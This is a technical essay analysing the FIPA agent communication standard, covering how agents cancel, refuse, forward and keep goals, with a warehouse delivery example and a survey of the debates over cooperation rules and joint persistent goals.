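In each of these protocols, the initiator can cancel at any point by sending a "cancel" message with the conversation identifier of the exchange. It can leave out the content, because FIPA lets the identifier indicate what the message refers to. The participant replies with "inform-done" if the cancellation has succeeded or "failure" if it has not. The "cancel" communicative act alone does not require this reply.

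FIPA says that a cancellation should "roughly" mean that the initiator has lost interest in the interaction, and that the agents should end it "in a manner acceptable to both". It does not define what is acceptable, and the exchange has no message for either agent to state its terms. If j has already picked up box017 when the cancellation arrives, j might take the box back, put it down in the aisle or finish the trip. j could answer "inform-done" after any of these, since that message confirms only that the interaction is over.

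The effects of cancelling an action and asynchrony are among the "real world issues" that FIPA explicitly leaves out of the protocols. For example, j may report the delivery just as i sends its cancellation, so the two messages cross. When i then receives an "inform-done" with the right conversation identifier, it has to read the content to find out whether j has delivered the box or stopped the delivery.

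An exchange can also end because one agent sends "not-understood". FIPA warns that this may terminate the whole protocol, and that termination "may imply" that any commitments made during the interaction are void. Each agent has to decide for itself whether those commitments still hold. If i does not understand j's condition about low priority and replies "not-understood", j may conclude that it no longer has to deliver the box while i still expects the delivery.

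### An agent that drops its goal without trying

Only the initiator can cancel, so j needs some other message to withdraw. Suppose that j has agreed without conditions to deliver box017 and could still do so, but drops the goal before starting, in favor of another order. The annex forbids this, since the delivery is neither done nor impossible, but a program with a queue of jobs might do it anyway. FIPA does not discuss what j should then send, so the answer has to come from its definitions.

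An agent that sends "refuse" asserts that the action is not feasible. In FIPA's example, an agent refuses to reserve a plane ticket because the customer's account has insufficient funds. The robot can deliver the box, so it cannot truthfully refuse. For the same reason, an agent that is able but unwilling to act cannot truthfully refuse even when it first receives a request, although the request protocol lets it choose whether to agree.

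A "failure" message would satisfy FIPA's formula in this case but not its description. FIPA describes the message as telling another agent that an attempt did not succeed, and j has made no attempt. The formula requires only that some single event has just taken place, that the action was feasible and intended before that event, and that the agent has neither done the action nor still intends it. The event need not be an attempt, so the arrival of the other order would qualify. A developer who worked from the formula could therefore have j send "failure", and a receiver whose developer worked from the description would wrongly conclude that j had tried.

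The description and formula for "cancel" also differ. According to the description, an agent uses it to withdraw its intention that another agent act, but the formula doesn't restrict who performs the action. The formula alone would allow j to cancel its own delivery, though the protocols allow only the initiator to cancel.

If j changes its mind after agreeing to the delivery, the primitive act "disconfirm" fits best. It lets j correct i's belief that j intends the delivery, without claiming that the delivery is impossible or that j has tried to make it. But the request protocol has no place for this message after an agreement, and no rule obliges j to send it.

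The formulas cause a further problem even when j has made an honest attempt. "Failure" is a form of inform, so its sender must not think that the receiver already has a view on the content. Part of the content is that j no longer intends the delivery. Since j has told i that it does intend it, j will normally think that i believes this and so considers the content false. Strictly, j should disconfirm i's belief instead. The protocol therefore requires j to send a "failure" message even though doing so violates a precondition of that act. A program built from the English descriptions would send the message anyway.

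The acts "refuse" and "failure" are easily confused, and FIPA's own rules for "request-when" conflict over which one to send. Under the library of acts, a receiver that can no longer honour its commitment should send "refuse". The protocol for the same act requires "failure" from a participant that agrees and then becomes unable to perform the action, and allows "refuse" only at the start. If the agent becomes unable to act before the condition has come true, "refuse" fits the definitions better, because the action is infeasible and the agent has not attempted it, but the protocol does not allow "refuse" at that stage.

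### Forwarding a goal

When a goal passes through an intermediary, the final recipient may not learn whose goal it is. With an ordinary "proxy" message, agent j forwards agent i's message under j's name. In FIPA's example, the message asks video-on-demand servers for "SF" programmes. Because a request conveys that its sender wants the action done, each server may infer that j wants the programmes, but not that i does.

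Under the brokering protocol, the servers' answers return through j, which must record the original sender and conversation identifier so that it can pass the answers on. Only j's record then shows where the goal came from. Under the recruiting protocol, j fills in the "reply-to" field so that the servers can answer i directly. But i may have designated a different agent to receive the answers, so a server that sees an unfamiliar name in that field cannot tell whether it belongs to the agent that wants the programmes.

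Brokering also affects what i learns about the outcome. If j has approached several agents, it may combine their answers into one, and it must decide whether to resolve any contradictions itself or pass them on. FIPA cautions brokers against directly forwarding a "failure" from one agent, since this would end the brokering exchange. This is sensible because the other agents may still succeed, but i may never learn that one of them failed.

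"Propagate" creates a chain or tree of such messages. The sender, i, performs the embedded act towards the receiver, j, and also asks j to forward the whole message to further agents. Each agent that forwards it replaces the sender and receiver names in both the outer and embedded messages. FIPA's example sends a search for video servers from one broker to the next, with a limit on the number of hops. A broker at the fourth hop sees the third broker's name and would have to trace the request back through each earlier broker to reach i.

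These changes make it harder for i to withdraw its goal. To send "cancel" properly, i must believe that the receiver thinks, or at least suspects, that i wants the action. But the video servers have heard only that j wants it, so they would normally have no belief about i for the cancellation to correct. The weak form of proxy would avoid this, because j would tell the servers that i intends to make the request. FIPA mentions the weak form as a possibility but did not give it its own message type.

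### box017 with a third agent

The same problem can arise without a proxy message, when an agent agrees to do something and then asks another agent to do it. In this extension of the delivery example, j passes the job to another robot, k, and i then changes its mind. Both agreements are unconditional, and both conversations use the request protocol.

| Step | What happens | What the rules require | Met? |
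|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i asks j to deliver box017 | i wants the delivery and does not believe that j already intends it | Yes |
| 2 | j agrees | j intends the delivery | Yes |
| 3 | j asks k to deliver box017, in a new conversation | j wants k to deliver it and does not believe that k already intends to | Yes |
| 4 | k agrees | k intends the delivery | Yes |
| 5 | i cancels its request to j | i no longer wants the delivery and believes that j thinks it does | Yes |
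| 6 | j answers "inform-done" | j believes that its interaction with i is over | Yes |
| 7 | j sends k nothing | No rule applies | – |
| 8 | k delivers the box and reports this to j | k reports the result to the agent that asked | Yes |

At step 3, FIPA's logic treats a delivery by k as a different action from a delivery by j. The example therefore assumes that i and j both take "deliver" to include having another robot do it. The original request specifies no ontology that would settle this, and the request protocol has no rule on whether a participant may give its work to another agent.

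After step 6, i no longer has the goal, but k does. By the annex's definition, j still has it too, since a cancellation gives j no reason to drop it. Even if j's developer has made it drop cancelled goals anyway, FIPA allows but does not require j to use "cancel" to tell k that it has lost the intention. Either way, k delivers a box to meet a goal that i no longer has, and every message the agents sent is correct.

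The rule about ending an interaction in a manner acceptable to both agents is too vague to establish that j has done anything wrong. FIPA offers it only as a rough interpretation and expressly leaves out nested protocols, which would include a conversation that j started in order to fulfil its agreement with i. The rule could still be read to mean that j broke it, since i would not accept the box arriving anyway, and this reading is probably closer to what a person would expect of a cancelled order.

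Of the three agents, only j would notice the divergence from the messages it sees. The scheduler, i, does not know that k exists, and k does not know that i made the original request. Someone who read the logs of both conversations could spot the same box and coordinates in each, but the conversations have different identifiers, and no standard field links the second to the first.

The standard has an optional way to prevent this. FIPA notes that an agent can make its agreement conditional on a later message, so that a contractor waits until the manager is ready. If k had agreed to deliver the box only after a go-ahead from j, and j had agreed on the same terms with i, the box would not have been delivered without a go-ahead. This would add two messages per job, and each agent would have to wait for the go-ahead from the agent above before giving its own.

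The table below summarises what the standard covers at each stage. "Untestable" means that an observer cannot settle the matter from the messages alone. The observer could still, for example, go to location (12, 19) and check whether the box is there.

| Stage | Defined and observable | Defined but untestable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting | The type of act and, within a protocol, a conversation identifier | The sender wants the action done | A field for the agent or person with whom the goal originated |
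| Agreeing | An "agree" or "refuse" message, although "agree" is sometimes optional | The agent intends the action, or believes it infeasible | A check that both agents understand the action in the same way |
| Keeping the goal | Nothing | The agent keeps the goal until it believes it achieved or unachievable | A rate for re-checking conditions, and a routine confirmation that the goal still stands |
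| Reporting | A result or failure after agreement, in protocols that require one | The report is true, and a failure followed a real attempt | A deadline for finishing the work |
| Withdrawing | The initiator's "cancel" and the participant's answer | The initiator has lost the intention | The effect on work in progress, and a step for a participant that changes its mind |
| Forwarding | The forwarded message, with the intermediary as its sender | The intermediary itself meets the preconditions of the message | A duty to pass on a cancellation |

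## The case for making agents keep one another's goals

Under FIPA's definitions, a scheduler that asks a robot to deliver box017 has no reason to expect the robot to act on the request. Some researchers thought a language with this gap was incomplete. France Telecom, whose logic FIPA adopted, wanted every agent to follow a rule of cooperation. Cohen, Levesque and their co-authors wanted the messages themselves to create a commitment between sender and receiver.

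### France Telecom's proposal

*Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, by Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, proposed a language called ARCOL and three cooperation protocols. ARCOL had the four primitive acts that FIPA later used, and a fifth for telling another agent what a description refers to. It also had the stricter precondition for requests, still in FIPA's annex, that the sender must believe the receiver has no goal of acting.

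The language and the protocols came from ARTIMIS, software France Telecom had developed to converse with callers. A laboratory version answered questions about the company's directory of voice services. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget (1997), in *ARTIMIS*, describe a purpose-built reasoning engine that works directly from axioms of rationality, communication and cooperation. The submission to FIPA claimed that ARTIMIS could therefore be guaranteed to follow its specification, for example by keeping its commitments.

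That guarantee would cover only agents that ran France Telecom's engine, and the company was promoting its own product. But ARTIMIS showed that a program could run on such axioms at a tolerable speed. According to the company's patent *Model and method for using an interactive rational agent*, filed in 1999, the system responded within two seconds on one Sun workstation and within five on a slower one.

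Sadek and his co-authors complained that KQML had no messages for promising, accepting a proposal or agreeing to act, and doubted that agents could communicate robustly without a way to express such commitments. ARCOL let an agent inform another of its own intention, which is how FIPA later defined "agree". However, this message only reports an intention that the agent already has, so the protocols had to supply a reason for the agent to form one.

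### The minimal cooperation protocol

The most basic of the three was the Minimal Cooperativeness Protocol (MCP), which France Telecom meant every agent to follow. Sadek and colleagues argued for it with an example in which agent A1 asks agent A2 whether a statement is true. If both respect the meanings of the messages, A2 knows that A1 wants an answer, but A2 "is in no way constrained to react". The MCP therefore requires an agent to adopt any intention it recognises in another agent, unless it has an objection.

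The patent gives a more exact wording. If j thinks that i intends p, and j does not intend the opposite, then j adopts the intention that i should come to know that p is the case. In the symbols used earlier, this becomes:

```
(Bⱼ Iᵢ p ∧ ¬Iⱼ ¬p) → Iⱼ Bᵢ p
```

In FIPA's barbecue example, the MCP would make Sally try to tell Harry whether it is raining, unless she intended to keep him from knowing. Without some rule of cooperation, Harry can use the theory to choose which message to send, but it gives him no grounds for expecting the message to work.

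The rule has a surprising consequence for requests. According to the formula, the robot does not just intend to deliver the box. It intends the scheduler to believe that the box has arrived. With the properties that FIPA kept, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The scheduler, i, requests the delivery, so the robot, j, believes that i intends it (Property 4).
2. The robot has no intention of keeping the box away from location (12, 19), so by the MCP it intends i to believe that the box is there.
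3. An "inform" message would produce this belief, so j intends to send one (Property 1).
4. The message is feasible only if j itself believes that the box is there. It does not, so it intends to reach that belief (Property 2).

The natural way for j to reach that belief is to move the box, although learning that another robot had moved it would also suffice. Since an intention is a persistent goal, j keeps it until it thinks either that i believes the box has arrived or that i never will. This one rule therefore requires the robot to follow through and report its success, even if the agents have not named an interaction protocol.

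### Where the rule falls short

The MCP does not require agents to report failure. If a forklift crushes box017, j may conclude that it will never be able to tell i that the box has arrived. It may then drop its intention and send nothing. It would have to explain this to i only if it also recognised that i wanted to hear about failures.

The rule also does not end an intention it has created. When i cancels, j stops believing that i wants the delivery, so the rule no longer gives j a reason to adopt the goal. But j has already adopted it, so the MCP, like FIPA's annex, would leave j committed to the cancelled delivery.

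The principle also applies to any intention an agent recognises, including one in a message addressed to somebody else. France Telecom acknowledged in the patent that the principle expresses much more than minimal cooperation, since an agent that learns of another's objectives will help as long as those objectives do not contradict its own. For example, a robot with forty orders waiting has no intention that conflicts with the forty-first, so it has to adopt that one too.

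Even a conflict between two clients may not count as an objection. Suppose a second scheduler wants box017 to stay at the loading dock all day. The robot intends to take the box to (12, 19) and knows that the box will then no longer be at the dock. In France Telecom's logic, an agent does not intend everything it foresees. The patent's example is an agent that connects to a network knowing that this may add to congestion, without intending to add to it. By the same reasoning, the robot does not intend the box to be away from the dock, so the formula requires it to adopt the second scheduler's goal too. A developer would have to add a rule for choosing between the two goals.

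### The corrective protocol and dropped goals

The other two protocols were optional. Sadek and colleagues illustrated them with a travel assistant that asks a hotel's booking agent for a double room with a bath and satellite television for under 300 francs. No such room is free. If the agent gave the literal reply, "0", the assistant would have to try the other combinations of bathroom and television its user would accept, and each would also get a "0".

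Under the Corrective-Answers Protocol (CAP), the hotel's agent replies that it has no double rooms under 300 francs, and none with both a bath and satellite television. The assistant can then skip the other questions. Under the Suggestive-Answers Protocol (SAP), the hotel's agent adds that two double rooms are free at 450 francs, one with a bath and ordinary television and the other with a shower and satellite television.

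CAP rests on a principle that could do more for follow-through than the hotel example suggests. An agent acts to correct another's belief whenever it holds the opposite belief and considers itself competent on the matter. In symbols, where Comp(j, φ) means that j is competent about φ:

```
Bⱼ(¬φ ∧ Bᵢ φ ∧ Comp(j, φ)) → Iⱼ Bᵢ ¬φ
```

Let φ be the statement "j intends to deliver box017". The robot has agreed, so the scheduler believes φ. The robot then drops the job in favour of another order. It now believes that φ is false and thinks that the scheduler still believes φ. It is also competent, because agents in this logic are never wrong about their own intentions. The correction principle therefore requires the robot to tell the scheduler, although no FIPA rule does.

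The correction principle would also help when j has passed the delivery to a second robot, k, and i then cancels. If j's developer has made it drop cancelled goals, j no longer wants k to deliver the box, but k still believes that j does. The principle would require j to tell k that it has dropped the goal, which FIPA's rules do not.

France Telecom made CAP optional because CAP also required agents to work out which parts of a complex request had caused it to fail, and not every agent could do that. Reporting a dropped goal takes far less reasoning. FIPA could have required corrections about an agent's own intentions and left the hotel's more elaborate answers optional, but the submission did not propose this.

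### How the cooperation rule disappeared

FIPA's draft of early 1997 included the MCP and a second cooperation principle, and researchers in Maryland objected that these principles did not belong in a communication language. The standard includes neither. The October 2000 edition of FIPA's act library already had the five properties that connect intentions, acts and observers, but it had no cooperation principle, and the 2002 edition has none either.

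It is unclear when FIPA removed the rule. FIPA approved version 1.0 of its 1997 specifications in October 1997 and version 2.0 by July 1998. The October 2000 edition took its account of the formal logic from the language specification in version 2.0. If FIPA copied that text without changes, the rule had been removed by July 1998.

It is also unclear why FIPA removed the rule that agents must adopt one another's intentions. In a press release after its April meeting in Reston, Virginia, FIPA (1997) announced that it had revised the language to make it easier for KQML agents to switch. The rule might have made switching harder, but the press release does not mention cooperation. The change history in the 2000 edition does not explain the removal either.

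FIPA adopted only part of France Telecom's theory. It included the reasoning by which a sender chooses a request and the rule that an agent keeps a goal once it has one, but left out the rule that gave the receiver a reason to take on the sender's goal.

### Goals that a team holds together

A different approach came from research on teamwork. In 1990 Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes published *On Acting Together*, and Cohen and Levesque developed the theory in *Teamwork* the following year. They pointed out that drivers who agree to travel in convoy are a team, unlike drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by following signs and rules. If one driver in the convoy decides to turn back, we expect that driver to tell the others.

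An individual's persistent goal does not produce this duty. Suppose two drivers each have a persistent goal that the convoy reach the coast. One hears on the radio that the road has flooded and now believes the goal is impossible. She can therefore drop it and drive home without signalling, while the other driver carries on towards the flood.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes prevented this with a weaker kind of goal that outlasts the discovery. An agent has a weak goal of achieving p with a partner if one of these holds:

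- it does not believe that p is true yet, and wants p to become true;
- it believes that p is true, can never be true or no longer matters, and wants both partners to believe this mutually.

Mutual belief means that both believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. "No longer matters" refers to a background condition q, the reason for pursuing the goal. For the convoy, q might be that a friend at the coast is expecting them.

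A joint persistent goal then has three parts, where MB stands for mutual belief, WG for a weak goal, and ◇p for p being true now or later:

```
JPG(i, j, p, q) ≡
    MB ¬p
  ∧ MB (Cᵢ ◇p ∧ Cⱼ ◇p)
  ∧ Until(MB p ∨ MB □¬p ∨ MB ¬q,  MB (WGᵢ ∧ WGⱼ))
```

The partners mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it. They also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q has failed. A driver who learns about the flood can immediately stop trying to reach the coast, but she has to keep trying to tell her partner, because the joint goal ends only when the belief is mutual.

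### Requests that ask for a commitment

Smith and Cohen used this theory in 1996 to define the messages of a communication language. They treat a request as an attempt, which has a result the sender hopes for and a lesser result it intends to secure. The sender hopes that the receiver will perform the action, and will commit to performing it for as long as the sender remains committed to having it done. At the least, the sender intends the receiver to believe that they both understand that the sender wants this.

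The receiver sends "agree" to tell the sender that it has taken on the commitment. This differs from FIPA's "agree" in two ways. The commitment depends on the sender's goal, so the receiver can drop it once the sender has lost interest. It is also a commitment to a partner, so the receiver has to tell the sender if it finds that the action is done or impossible.

Under Smith and Cohen's definitions, the robot's commitment depends on a background condition q, which here is that the scheduler still wants the goal achieved. When the robot learns that q is false, it can drop the goal. FIPA's annex gives the robot no such reason to stop after a cancellation.

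The table below shows the delivery with three agents under these rules. As before, j passes the job to k, and i then changes its mind.

| Step | What happens | What the commitments require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i asks j to deliver box017 | i is committed to the delivery, and seeks a commitment from j that depends on its own |
| 2 | j agrees | i and j owe each other news about the delivery |
| 3 | j asks k to deliver the box | j seeks a commitment from k that depends on j's |
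| 4 | k agrees | j and k owe each other news about the delivery |
| 5 | i changes its mind and cancels | i cannot simply drop the goal, and has to tell j |
| 6 | j acknowledges the cancellation | j may drop the goal, because i no longer wants the delivery |
| 7 | j cancels its request to k | j has lost the goal on which k's commitment depends, and has to tell k |
| 8 | k acknowledges and leaves the box where it is | k may drop the goal, because j no longer wants the delivery |

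The difference is at step 7, where FIPA's rules required nothing of j. The agents exchange eight messages instead of seven, but k avoids a wasted trip. In a chain of n agents, a full cancellation with acknowledgements takes 2(n − 1) messages.

The chain also works without a field for the goal's originator. The second robot, k, never learns that i exists and does not need to, because its commitment depends on j's, and j's depends on i's. A cancellation can pass down the chain one link at a time, but every link has to work. If j crashes after step 6, k will still deliver the box.

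Under these rules, j cannot drop box017 just because a more attractive order arrives, since the delivery is still possible and i still wants it. If j wants that freedom, it has to negotiate in advance to make the absence of urgent orders part of q. It would then have to tell i when an urgent order came in.

The rules do not ensure that the agents mean the same thing by the goal. If i and j read the coordinates differently, each can believe that they share the goal, and j will report in good faith that the box has arrived. Joint persistent goals therefore cover only part of cross-checking. They address whether each agent still holds the goal, but depend on the agents understanding it the same way.

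### Does a persistent goal lead to action?

The theory of joint goals builds on Cohen and Levesque's account of individual persistence. Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that, under this account, an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. The objection also applies to teams. Partners can adopt a joint goal only if they mutually believe it is currently unmet, so two robots that have just rung a bell together cannot adopt the joint goal of having just rung it.

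Singh also objected to the link between persistence and success. Cohen and Levesque had proved that a persistent goal eventually comes true under certain conditions. Their proof assumes that:

- the agent does not keep any goal forever;
- the agent believes p only if p is true;
- the agent will not conclude that p is impossible before it drops the goal.

The agent must therefore eventually drop the goal. By the definition of a persistent goal, it must first believe either that p is true or that p is impossible. The last assumption rules out the second belief, so the agent comes to believe p. Since it is right about p, p must be true.

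This proof does not require the agent to do anything, or even to be able to. A room agent could want Room 12 to be booked, never send a booking and still meet the definition of having a persistent goal. If it also met the assumptions, somebody would eventually have to book the room, but only because the assumptions rule out every other way for the goal to end. Singh concluded that persistence alone does not explain success, which also depends on what the agent can do and what it does.

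One reply is that an intention, for both FIPA and Cohen and Levesque, involves the agent's own action as well as persistence. That answers the case of an agent that only wants something, but it leaves open how soon the agent must start acting.

Joint persistent goals have the same weakness. A robot that agrees to deliver box017 and then waits indefinitely has neither achieved the goal nor found it impossible, so it has nothing to announce to its partner. The agents can fix this by including a deadline in the goal. If they commit to having box017 at (12, 19) by noon and the box isn't there by then, the goal has become impossible, and the robot has to tell its partner.

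### Acknowledgements without end

Joint persistent goals end only when the partners have a mutual belief, and it is hard to see how they could be sure they have one. When i cancels, j may not receive the message, so i needs an acknowledgement. But j then doesn't know whether its acknowledgement has arrived or whether i is still waiting for it. If i acknowledges the acknowledgement, i doesn't know whether that message has arrived either.

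Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that this problem has no solution for common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Write E φ for "everyone knows φ". Then:

```
Common(φ) ≡ E φ ∧ E E φ ∧ E E E φ ∧ …
```

In the usual illustration, two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, but their messengers may be captured on the way. Suppose that some number of delivered messages, say five, would make it common knowledge that they will attack at dawn. The general who sent the fifth message can't tell whether it arrived, so if the plan is common knowledge after five deliveries, it must already be common knowledge after four. The same argument applies to the fourth message and to each one before it, so the plan could be common knowledge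 only if it was before anyone sent a messenger.

The problem arises even when every message arrives, as long as delivery takes an uncertain time, because the sender then never knows exactly when the receiver has learned something. Halpern and Moses therefore concluded that agents in practical systems cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) recounts later work in economics that found a related failure even with synchronised clocks.

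If joint persistent goals required common knowledge, two agents could never complete a cancellation, so each would have to keep sending notices about a delivery that neither wanted. They could not properly begin a joint goal either, because it starts with a mutual belief that both want the same thing.

### Settling for less than common knowledge

Cohen and Levesque's theory requires mutual belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. If both agents assume that messages arrive, and each assumes that the other assumes this too, one cancellation and one reply can give them a mutual belief. Smith and Cohen require even less for a request, since the sender only has to get the receiver to believe that a mutual belief exists.

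The drawback is that the agents will sometimes be wrong. Suppose j cancels its request to k and assumes the message has arrived, but the network loses it. Then j believes it has done its duty, while k sets off with the box. A timeout would reduce the risk, because j could repeat the message until it received an acknowledgement. The last acknowledgement could still get lost, but that would cause only a few unnecessary repeats, since k would already have stopped.

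Halpern and Moses offered weaker kinds of common knowledge for similar reasons. In one, everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval of one another, and in another, everyone learns it eventually. An interval of five minutes would be enough for the delivery if k never starts a job within ten minutes of agreeing to it. These variants help when a network delivers every message after an uncertain delay, but not in the case of the two generals, whose messengers may never arrive.

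Researchers have continued to look for versions of common knowledge that suit particular kinds of coordination. *Common Knowledge, Regained* proposes one that can support familiar analyses in changing situations where the traditional kind does not arise. The impossibility result therefore means that agents cannot be certain about a joint goal, but they can still be required to make a reasonable effort to tell their partners.

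### Helicopters that wait for a dead scout

Even if agents can fulfil a duty to notify, doing so might take too many messages to be practical. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) addressed this problem with STEAM, a general set of teamwork rules built on joint intentions. He applied it to two simulations of military helicopters and to simulated football.

In earlier versions of the helicopter simulation, programmers wrote coordination plans by hand for the situations they expected. In one run, a company of helicopters waited at a holding point while a scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Each waiting helicopter kept its goal, as the definition of an individual persistent goal requires, because it did not believe the mission was complete or impossible.

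In STEAM, agents form a joint intention before they start a step that needs the whole team. The leader broadcasts a request for commitment, and nobody starts until all the others have replied. The team builds a hierarchy of these intentions, one for the mission and others for its steps. Agents also track how each member's role contributes to the step. If losing the scout helicopter makes a step unachievable, the team forms a new joint intention to replan and can give the scout's job to another helicopter.

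Tambe did not have agents announce every change. A helicopter may see its teammates land, for example, and infer that they consider the flight finished. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of leaving it out:

```
send the message if  τ × M > K
```

Here τ is the probability that the teammates do not already know the news, M is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and K is the cost of the message. Suppose M is 50 and K is 1. If there is a 1% chance that the teammates don't know, the expected cost of silence is 0.5, which is less than K, so the agent says nothing. At 10%, the expected cost is 5, so it sends the message. In a war simulation, K can be high because a radio message may reveal a helicopter's position.

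Tambe compared teams that used this rule with teams that always communicated to maintain their joint commitments, and the selective teams sent far fewer messages. This is good evidence that a duty to notify need not overload a network, but weaker evidence for putting such a duty in a standard, because one research group wrote the rules for every helicopter, and the team members shared a mission and had no reason to mislead one another. FIPA's agents might belong to firms that had never dealt with each other.

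Selective communication would still have spared k its wasted trip with box017. Because k cannot observe that i has changed its mind, τ is close to 1, and a short message costs much less than a trip across the warehouse. The calculation is harder when j and k belong to different firms. A helicopter company bears the consequences of both its messages and its confusion, but in the warehouse j's owner would pay for the message and k's owner for the trip, so j would send the cancellation only if its developer had included k's losses in M.

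## The case for leaving follow-through to each agent

A standards body, unlike Tambe's group, does not control the agents that will use its language. KQML's designers concluded that a standard should fix the messages and assume as little as possible about how an agent takes on, keeps or drops a goal.

### The Maryland comments

FIPA's early 1997 draft defined messages using a detailed theory of the agents that send them. It still included the MCP, France Telecom's rule that agents adopt one another's intentions. Two researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), wrote comments on the draft. UMBC's *KQML Papers and presentations* identifies them as Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin and dates the comments 28 February 1997. Neither was neutral, because Finin had co-chaired the group that wrote KQML's 1993 specification and Labrou had worked out a formal semantics for KQML in his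 doctoral thesis.

Many of their comments were questions a programmer would have had to settle. They found three versions of the definition of "inform" within two pages and asked which was final. They also noted that an agent might be unable to send the same information again, because it would believe the receiver already knew it. They thought this reasonable if all agents followed the same theory, but asked what would happen if some did not. For example, a robot might tell a scheduler about an empty shelf, and if the scheduler then restarted and lost its data, the robot would still believe the scheduler knew.

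The draft stated that asking a question does not oblige the receiver to reply, so Labrou and Finin presumed that the obligation had to come from the MCP. But then the meaning of a question would depend on a rule of conduct that not every agent would follow. They argued that one of the draft's two cooperation principles, and perhaps both, had nothing to do with the language.

### Three agents that do not fit

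Labrou and Finin tested the draft on three imaginary agents. The first has limited resources, so it keeps its persistent goals in a list of fixed length and drops the most recent ones when the list overflows. Suppose a room agent has space for 100 bookings and already holds 100 when a calendar agent asks for Room 12. The MCP requires the room agent to adopt the goal, since it doesn't intend to keep the room free. The agent adopts the goal, then drops it because the list is full. It may have sent "agree" in between, and the message was true when it was sent. But Room 12 is neither booked nor unavailable, so the agent has broken the rule about keeping goals.

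Every program has some limit of this kind. An agent with a full list could solve this by refusing, but the MCP did not count lack of space as an objection. Labrou and Finin asked whether the MCP would still work with such an agent, and whether the developer would have to check.

The second agent is a pessimist that routinely drops its goals because it does not believe it can achieve them. Labrou and Finin asked what would prevent this, assuming that FIPA's persistent goal followed Cohen and Levesque's definition. Nothing in that definition prevents it. A robot could agree to deliver box017, conclude a second later that the aisle is permanently blocked, and drop the goal. The definition does not require grounds for that belief, so a robot could comply without ever delivering anything.

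The pessimist is a more serious problem than the full list because it follows the official theory exactly. FIPA could have required an agent to have good evidence before giving up. But FIPA would then have had to define good evidence for warehouse robots, travel agents and everything else that might use the language, and the standard would have covered still more of each agent's design.

The third agent never gives up a goal. It controls devices with a few fixed settings and always does what it is asked, so its programmer saw no need for a rule about impossible goals. Labrou and Finin asked whether the programmer would have to work out that this design was a special case of FIPA's. Cohen and Levesque's definition sets only a minimum period for keeping a goal, so an agent that keeps one longer seems to comply.

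The difference matters when a device breaks. The formula that FIPA later adopted for "failure" has the sender state that it no longer intends the action. A controller that never gives up still intends it, so it cannot truthfully send "failure" when a motor burns out, and its client may wait longer than it would with a less committed agent.

Labrou and Finin concluded that the message definitions had come to include a theory of agency. Even agents that shared the theory might differ slightly in design, and in an open system a developer can assume very little about how somebody else's agent works inside. Their cases support this conclusion well, but they do not show that every duty would be unsuitable, since a duty to send a message by a certain time does not depend on how an agent stores its goals.

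### "Worse is better"

Labrou and Finin ended by appealing to "worse is better", a phrase from Richard Gabriel's essay on why the programming language Lisp lost out to C. In Gabriel's account, the people behind Lisp tried to do the right thing in every case. C was cruder but easier to implement, so it spread quickly and its users improved it afterwards.

Labrou and Finin advised FIPA to follow the example of the C programming language by getting its own language mostly right, putting fewer constraints on the agents and seeing what happened. Nobody had much experience of using agents in large applications, so FIPA could not know which theory of agency would suit those applications.

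KQML had already tried this approach. Labrou and Finin explain in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that its designers deliberately prescribed little about how an agent works, so that developers could make their own choices. The results were mixed, because different KQML systems often could not work together. But Labrou and Finin attribute much of this to small differences in how programs parsed messages, queued them and named agents. A stricter theory of intention would not have helped a program find another agent. They also expected most programmers whose agents did not represent beliefs and intentions to follow their own intuitive understanding of a message.

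But the comparison with C has limits. A C program can be useful to its owner even if nobody else uses C, whereas an agent gains little from a message that other agents interpret differently. A crude first version also improves only if someone keeps revising it. FIPA completed its standard in 2002 and later became inactive, so the standard's gaps have not been filled through experience.

### Agents with different owners

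The test cases concern agents that do not fit a shared theory of goals. Other agents could follow the MCP, but their owners would have good reasons not to want them to.

A rule that makes agents adopt one another's goals lets any outsider give work to a company's software. Suppose a rival firm's agent asks the room agent to reserve every room for Thursday. Under the MCP, the room agent has no ground to decline. Its developer could add an intention to serve only the company's staff, but then the owner would be deciding whom the agent helps, as critics of the rule wanted.

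UMBC lists a 1995 design for secure KQML messages that would let agents verify one another's identity and prevent senders from denying messages they had sent. With this design, the room agent would know for certain that the rival had made the request, but it would still need a rule for deciding whether to help.

Different owners also build their agents differently. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) objects that most applications involve autonomous agents of varied design, whose beliefs and intentions nobody can determine uniformly. Finin and Labrou (1999) taught in a tutorial that autonomy encourages disregard for the internal structure of other agents, which need only share a common language.

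An agent's owner may not want to be responsible for everything that follows from what the agent has told others. In *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin give an example in which agent A tells agent B that X is true, and later that X implies Y. B can conclude that A believes Y under FIPA's logic, where an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but not under Labrou and Finin's own account of KQML. They consider this an advantage of their account, because A may be too simple to draw the conclusion or may not want other agents to hold it liable for its private reasoning.

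They suggest that agents with a richer theory could identify it in an extra message parameter, which would let receivers draw further conclusions. A warehouse owner could use such a parameter to announce that its robots keep every goal until the client cancels it. A scheduler that trusted the owner could rely on this, and FIPA would not have to impose the same rule on everyone.

FIPA's example of Harry and Sally supports part of the argument from autonomy. Sally is independent and may be busy, but the MCP would still make her try to answer.

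But this example is about taking on a goal, not keeping one. Suppose Sally has told Harry that she will look out of the window and call him back. She chose to tell him this, and Harry has stopped asking other people. Requiring her to tell him if she changes her mind would restrict her much less than requiring her to help in the first place.

The argument from autonomy is therefore strong against the MCP but weak against the duty that Smith and Cohen attached to an agreement. Opponents of that duty need the other argument, that a standard should not depend on one theory of what it means to hold a goal.

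### What is known about FIPA's reasons

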